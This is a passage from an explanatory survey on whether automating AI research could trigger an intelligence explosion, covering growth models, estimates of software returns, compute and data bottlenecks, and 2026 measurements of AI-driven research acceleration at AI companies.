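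The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that A measures efficiency here, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but does not include any rise in its intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

It is a lower bound only if AI can do all the research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers the case where some tasks still need people, and separates two returns. The efficiency return is how fast effective computing power grows as technology improves. The capability return is how fast the remaining human-only tasks stop holding research back. An explosion requires λ times the smaller return to exceed β. If λ is 0.8, β is 0.5 and the efficiency return is 1, the efficiency return is high enough for an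 explosion. But if the capability return is 0.5, the product is 0.4, and growth slows even if the copies become much cheaper to run.

### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use r in a second sense, for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's model this is the ratio λ/β. The ratio and the exponent both have a threshold of 1, but their values differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

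Eth and Davidson explain the ratio with a toy model in which AIs write papers, each AI writes one a month, and the number of computers is fixed. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI needs two months. The same computers can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (two, six, eighteen), the waiting times are 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the waiting times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and they keep shrinking. The infinite series of waiting times adds up to eight months, so efficiency would become infinite by then. Growth is exponential only if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

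Researchers estimate the ratio by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Forethought takes most of its estimates from the research group Epoch. The last column of the table gives the exponent that each estimate would imply if AI did the research and no effort were duplicated (λ = 1).

| Field | Estimated ratio λ/β | Exponent of A if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
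| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a logic problem) | 3.5 | 1.71 |

Chess, one of Yudkowsky's examples of fast progress in software, is the only field below the threshold. Chess programs improved a great deal, but the research effort grew faster. Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where the ratio plausibly lies between 0.8 and 2.4. Preliminary analysis by Epoch suggests that the ratio for language models is at least as high.

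Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Improvements that combine with better training, such as the tools and prompts people build around a model, might double the ratio. New capabilities that do not show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess is 1 to 4. But the number of computers grew quickly during those years, and researchers may have found many of their algorithms only because they could run more and larger experiments. For a world with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

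That range does not settle the question. If λ is 1, a ratio of 0.5 means an exponent of 0, and A rises in a straight line, reaching 5 after four years in the example with k = 1. A ratio of 2 means an exponent of 1.5, and A goes to infinity after two years. Even in a fizzle, software could improve substantially. If the first doubling takes a month and the ratio is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a gain of about thirtyfold in ten months. With a ratio of 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole infinite series of doublings, including the first, takes 81 days.

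Other readings of the evidence are at least as cautious. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a typical software ratio of 1.25 from estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues and combines it with a λ of 0.4 to get a β of 0.32. If AI labour replaced all the research spending in that model, the exponent would be 1.08, just above the threshold of 1. The modellers allow for β to be uncertain by about a factor of ten, easily enough to put the exponent below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that Erdil and colleagues' evidence suggests growth towards infinity but is not conclusive. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to AI research at about 1, right at the threshold, before allowing for how much AI contributes.

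*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a further measurement problem. Existing estimates use training efficiency, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using a model after training. Nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates, so the estimates could be too high or too low. Growth in hardware, by contrast, probably makes them too high, because the gains attributed to researchers came partly from having more computers.

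### A reproduction number for AI research

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives AI research its own version of Fermi's k, which he calls the recursive reproduction number:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that survives testing, training and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, then R is 1.5, and a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If slow reviews reduce χ to 0.2, R is 0.6 and the gain fades. Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, on which λ in the Jones model corresponds to χa, and β to σ. When AI does all the research, R therefore equals λ/β, the ratio that Forethought estimates.

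R does not depend on how fast research is going. A company that doubles its staff and computers goes through its ideas twice as fast, which speeds up both the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas. Progress may be very quick while R is below 1, and may still look ordinary after R passes 1, because amplification is slow near the threshold. A steep curve on a benchmark therefore cannot show that R has passed 1.

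R can also start above 1 and later fall below it. In one of Burtsev's examples, ability x can rise from 0 to a limit of 1 within the current way of building AI, and σ is 2/(1 − x). With a constant realized gain χa of 3, R starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 when x reaches 1/3. After that, improvements no longer amplify one another unless a new approach moves the limit.

Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose a gain at either of two equal companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

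An improvement cannot help with research until it is in a working system. If the development cycle has length τ, a small gain can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain takes at least ten months to double. Adding researchers cannot push growth past this limit unless it shortens the cycle.

### Growth that never reaches infinity

Ord makes the length of the cycle, which he calls the generation time, central to his analysis. He begins by dropping the assumption that progress depends on a power of A. If dA/dt is some other function f(A), the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the total time that all the small gains take:

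t* = ∫ dA/f(A).

If this integral is finite, A has a singularity in the mathematical sense. For f(A) = A^1.2, starting from 1, the integral is 5, which is why the last column of the growth table ends in year five. For f(A) = A log(A), the integral is infinite, so A is finite on every date, although it eventually overtakes every exponential. Starting from 2, A reaches 168 after two years and more than a million after three. This is double exponential growth, the kind that Kurzweil expected. The usual equation cannot produce it, since any r above 1 makes A infinite in a finite time.

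In continuous equations like these, growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time is a narrow special case. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case when AI improves in steps. An AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. If every generation takes a year, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity in that time, however large the steps are.

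Two hypothetical processes both start at A = 2. In the first, each generation takes a year and squares A. In the second, each generation only adds 1 to A, but the generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on.

| Generations completed | Fixed one-year generations: date | A, squared each time | Halving generations: date | A, plus 1 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 4 | 1 year | 3 |
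| 2 | 2 years | 16 | 1.5 years | 4 |
| 3 | 3 years | 256 | 1.75 years | 5 |
| 4 | 4 years | 65,536 | 1.875 years | 6 |
| 10 | 10 years | about 10³⁰⁸ | 1.998 years | 12 |

Infinitely many generations of the second process fit into two years, so A passes every finite number before the two years are up. In the first process, A never reaches infinity. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero too slowly to meet the first condition, because their sum is infinite.

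No real development process could follow the halving schedule for long, because the thirtieth generation would last only about six hundredths of a second. Ord therefore thinks infinite growth is much harder to achieve than the usual equation suggests. Progress could still be very fast without it. If AI made research run ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

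His results also limit what measurements can show. Suppose that A, a measure of AI, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, A follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and rises about 1,300-fold in a year, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. Whether a process does so depends on its entire future course, so a measured exponent above 1 so far is only weak evidence that it will.

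The choice of scale, which troubled Chalmers, matters less for this question than for others. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on its logarithm, but if a quantity A reaches infinity on some date, log(A) does so on the same date. However, some measures can become infinite without the system's abilities doing so. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making them, but its success rate is then only 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, but the system might still lack other abilities.

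In the course Ord finds plausible, human research first drives exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. The speed of this second exponential depends on which parts of the loop AI can shorten. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving its training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if the slower ones make no progress.

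## Inputs that could slow the loop: computing power, experiments, data and people

AI that does research adds thinking, but research also uses experiments, chips and data. These other inputs are the main reason Ord's slower loops take longer. How much the inputs hold back progress depends on how far extra thinking can replace them.

### Complements and substitutes

Suppose that testing an idea takes one experiment and a month of one researcher's thinking, and that the two are perfect complements, meaning neither can replace the other. A laboratory with ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a month tests ten ideas a month. If AI multiplies the thinking by a thousand, the laboratory still tests only ten. If researchers could instead work out in their heads what an experiment would show, thinking and experiments would be perfect substitutes, and more thinking would always help.

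Economists measure the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When one input becomes one per cent more expensive relative to another, a company that keeps its costs down shifts the ratio in which it uses them by σ per cent. In a standard formula, with thinking L and experimental computing power K weighted equally, research effort R is

R = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

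which becomes √(KL) when σ is 1. The table starts with K and L both at 1 and raises only L.

| σ | R when thinking rises 1,000-fold | R when thinking rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 266 | no ceiling |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 500.5 | no ceiling |

### Computing power for experiments

AI companies usually test an idea by training models with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not end up in a product. If more thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments, automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

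Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. In their model, if σ is above 1, an explosion occurs when λ exceeds β, as in Jones's equation. If σ equals 1 and thinking has half the weight in research, λ must exceed twice β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that progress would speed up even with a fixed human staff, which they find implausible.

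Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that time, and the size of the companies' response reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of computing. This gives a σ of 2.58, so computing power and researchers look like good substitutes.

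The second version of the model counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models, instead of raw computing power. If a company's research computing and the size of its training runs both double, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

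The two answers differ because the relevant prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of computing became cheaper relative to hiring a researcher, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as they would if it were a substitute for researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that one experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to hiring a researcher. Measured this way, computing's share of spending rose along with its relative price, as it would if computing and researchers were complements.

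Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. Training computing then cancels out of the equation, and the estimate depends only on how staff numbers changed. The first estimate falls to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently.

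Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, but that such runs may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. A company that can learn from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many with the same computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating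 to change them.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If computing power were a strict bottleneck, making it and research labour perfect complements, they would progress 90 per cent more slowly. But the researchers were imagining human teams with fewer chips, so their guesses may be a poor guide to a laboratory with thousands of times more researchers per chip.

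### Computing power for training and for running AI researchers

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model after its main training or by shortening the next run with more efficient methods, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. Progress in algorithms may also depend on training runs getting bigger. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, so this progress might slow if computing power stopped growing.

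Automated AI researchers also need chips to run on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's models. That would be plenty at first, but for progress to keep accelerating, the same chips would have to run a growing number of automated researchers.

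*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the returns to efficiency and to capability, scaled so that both must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion. It puts the efficiency return at 1.07 (95 per cent range 0.45 to 2.52) and the capability return at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of them, so the supply of automated researchers looks like a tighter limit than the tasks that only people can do.

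The capability figure depends on the strong assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. If some short tasks stay with people because they need good judgement, the figure is too high. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and training, although they compete for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

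### Data

If current trends continue, the supply of internet text for training language models will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. People may also be unable to provide useful demonstrations for a system that outperforms them.

The usual reply is that models can produce their own training data. In mathematics and programming, a model makes many attempts, a computer checks them, and the model learns from the successes. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change a training program and soon see whether the result improves. The method works less well in biology, where a test may need living cells and take weeks.

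Chen and colleagues report that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without an outside check, and that trying can make their answers worse. The need for data is therefore a more serious obstacle to improvement in every field than in AI research.

### Human judgement about what to try

Some researchers may be impossible to replace with any number of weaker ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Simple growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. If AI can write code but lacks the judgement of researchers like him, often called research taste, progress will still depend on a small number of people.

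*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this judgement by giving AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or adapting a trained model to a new task. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

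The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results, regardless of the computing power used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no such acceleration.

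These results bear on the dispute about experiments because they show that better judgement substitutes for computing power, at least in part. A researcher who chooses experiments twice as well gets the same result in half the time on the same chip. The effect of thinking for longer was less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 generate much more reasoning between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain.

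The problems were easier to judge than most research at AI companies, since each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested used computing power roughly half as efficiently, though with so few problems this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest human researchers measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

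None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Neither did the human submissions, so the test is weak evidence about whether AI or humans are better at invention. The test also gave everyone the problem in advance. Chen and colleagues consider choosing research directions the main remaining human bottleneck. They point out that better ways to check answers solve only part of it, because someone still has to decide which questions are worth asking.

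### Chip design and factories

All these limits are tighter if the number of chips is fixed, but AI could also help produce more and better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the materials.

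They expect AI to automate these loops in that order. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies have plenty of data on it. Chip research relies on specialists' unwritten knowledge and physical experiments. Factories need advanced robots, where progress has been slow. Each later loop would add to the earlier ones, giving three kinds of explosion. The table shows the room for growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

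| Kind of explosion | Loops it needs | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to print new chips | about 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | All three | Years, to build factories | about 90% | 10²³-fold, or 10³²-fold using all the sun's energy |

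Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the chances don't account for regulation or conflict. The case for chip technology is based on the historical record, in which each doubling of research inputs brought roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so the return on thinking alone must be lower. The case for factories is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials do not become too scarce.

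Thorstad objects that nobody can build mines and factories overnight. That limits the speed of a full-stack explosion but doesn't rule one out. Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual scenario in which software alone is not enough to drive an explosion. Progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after robots have expanded industry. In a bumpier scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then slows until chips catch up. In the fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

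Even without robots, the supply of chips is growing by about 3.3 times a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Better AI earns more money and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. Investors provide most of the money for now, so this loop depends on their expectations as well as on what AI earns.

### How large and fast a software explosion could be

Forethought models the software loop alone, holding computing power constant. The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This increases thinking 900-fold but speeds up research only about 15-fold. Thinking and experiments have equal weight in the model, with a σ of 1, so thinking 30 times as fast makes research about 5.5 times faster. The 30 copies contribute a further factor of only 2.8 because they duplicate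 some of each other's work. Forethought also considers surveys of researchers and settles on a speed-up of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

After this initial jump, the doubling time of software changes with each doubling:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − αλ).

Here α is the weight of thinking in research. Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so each doubling initially takes about 3 per cent less time than the last. The returns shrink steadily as software approaches its limits, which Forethought puts 6 to 16 years away at the recent rate of progress. In the median case, progress stops accelerating about a sixth of the way to those limits.

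Forethought concludes that there is about a 60 per cent chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in ten. A year of progress means a year at the pace of 2020 to 2024, from software and hardware together. Three such years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Fitting thirty years into one would require a major new approach to AI or an extraordinary gain in efficiency. Allowing time to train each new model from scratch hardly changes these results.

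This is a much smaller explosion than Yudkowsky's, and it still relies on favourable assumptions. If σ were 0.5 instead of 1, with the same equal weights, the 900-fold increase in thinking would not quite double research effort, and later increases would add almost nothing. Forethought admits that its estimate of the distance to the limits of software is mostly guesswork. On the other hand, the model assumes that the company gets no more chips, which would be surprising if the explosion took a year or more.

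### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) that AI will become central to its own development but that friction will prevent a fast takeoff. He expects progress to look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential. He quotes Allen's complexity brake, but his own evidence comes from the work of training language models.

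Lambert first objects that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An AI agent can keep lowering one measure of error, but a model that scores better is not always more useful. The best researchers balance many measures at once. He thinks over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. TasteVal doesn't refute this objection, because each of its problems has a single score to improve.

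Lambert considers the diminishing returns from adding more agents the biggest problem. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. An AI manager could remove the human limit, but Lambert expects diminishing returns there too, partly because, as Salvaggio also argues, similar models produce similar solutions. The last constraint is money. Leaders of AI companies have to decide which projects get scarce chips, and they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of computing power to machines working entirely by themselves.

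These frictions are real, but Lambert does not measure them, so they are better evidence for slower progress than for linear progress. Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck like the one in Thorstad's example of a partly improvable algorithm could turn an acceleration into a temporary "growth spurt". If training a model involves two processes that use equal resources and AI can improve only one, even a thousandfold improvement only about doubles overall efficiency. Progress would be fast at first and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model.

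### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also improve rapidly at AI research without doing so elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. The broad ones could lag far behind, for example if AI research needs only quick computer tests while other work needs data that nobody has collected.

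An acceleration of this kind would probably include much of mathematics and programming, where results are also easy to check. It might not produce superintelligence, because the machines might be no better than people at other work. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine rules out this possibility. Narrow progress might still spread, since a system very good at AI research could look for ways to learn from less data.

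Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is only weak evidence of a gap between narrow and broad capabilities, because firms can take years to adopt a technology that already works.

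## How strong the feedback measures at AI companies in 2026

Companies that build AI rely on it far more than most other firms do, and in 2026 they published figures on how much it contributes to their own research. These figures measure the share of the work that AI does, how much faster research goes as a result, and how much each better model adds to the research that produces the next one. The third measure is the strength of the feedback, which determines whether an acceleration can sustain itself and is the hardest of the three to measure.

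### Share, speed and feedback

Suppose a researcher spends half of each day writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI does all of the coding instantly, the researcher becomes only twice as productive, the same kind of bottleneck as in Thorstad's partly improvable algorithm. Research as a whole speeds up even less, since experiments also need computing power. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a rough formula for the pace of research:

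(speed of the researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If researchers work twice as fast with the same computing power, research speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. So AI could do all of the coding and still speed up research by less than 50%.

A speed-up can also fade. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, and a company hires enough people and buys enough chips to double its research effort every year. Its software efficiency then doubles every year. Now suppose AI makes the research twice as productive, permanently but only once. Efficiency triples in the first year, grows 2.3-fold in the second and 2.1-fold in the third, and then goes back to doubling. The company stays ahead of where it would have been, but its efficiency grows no faster than before. To keep tripling its efficiency, it would need AI to make research another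 1.5 times as productive every year. In a self-sustaining acceleration, that extra productivity would come from the gains in efficiency.

### What the companies report

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, but says "We are not there yet".

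The figure is 90 or 26 per cent depending on what one counts. Claude may write most of the code while people still decide what most of it is for.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these rates are weak evidence about the work they keep for themselves. Checking the work of an agent that fails three times in four may also take more time than the agent saves.

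A model's time horizon, which METR measures on its own tasks, is the task length, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A constant doubling time is not by itself a sign of an intelligence explosion, and the trend measures what models can do, not whether they have sped up research.

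The models did worse at tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's own evidence on judgement is more favourable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when the company compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. But that comparison involved choosing the next step in a project somebody else had set up, which is easier than inventing a useful evaluation from nothing.

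Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these fields, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

### From lines of code to the pace of research

Kwa tried to work out how much faster research goes from the amount of code that researchers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If they had spent half their time on coding before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard model gives

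researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

By the formula for the pace of research, this makes research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast.

The estimated gain in overall productivity hardly depends on whether code can replace other kinds of research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who get faster at coding shift their time to other tasks. They would then need to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and would be 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day coding, so they would need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce that much, and would be 2.9 times as productive overall.

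This stability holds only because the figure happens to be eight. If Anthropic's later figure of 45 counts code in the same way, the same equations give a researcher speed-up of 3.7 to 12, depending on how well code substitutes for other work, a range so wide that the amount of code is no longer a good guide to the speed-up.

Some of the increase may also come from writing longer code for the same task. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task. Kwa takes a central value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, the researcher speed-up falls to about 2. Some of the new code is barely useful, such as tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa still thinks the speed-up from coding agents was probably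 above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

Asking people directly how much AI speeds them up is even less reliable. In the experiment from early 2025, developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers the following year. The median reported speedup was threefold, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, because AI lets people quickly do many tasks that were not worth the time before.

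In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make the company indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The article calls a gain of that size very unlikely. An earlier review by METR (2026) of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

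### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) goes further than any earlier study by an outside group. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

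METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

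Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make their later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The estimate also relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. Such a jump would be a speed-up that fades, like that of the company whose productivity doubles only once. The newer internal models make the single-jump reading much harder to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7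 to 1.9.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches a doubled pace of progress with 80 per cent of the increase, on a logarithmic scale, due to AI (2^0.8 is about 1.7). They sharply shortened their forecasts as a result. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

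Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR could at least describe the evidence for the 1.9 figure in public, but its reasons for the 80 per cent figure, which matters more for Good's loop, are largely hidden.

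Anthropic's own published estimate was lower. In August the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

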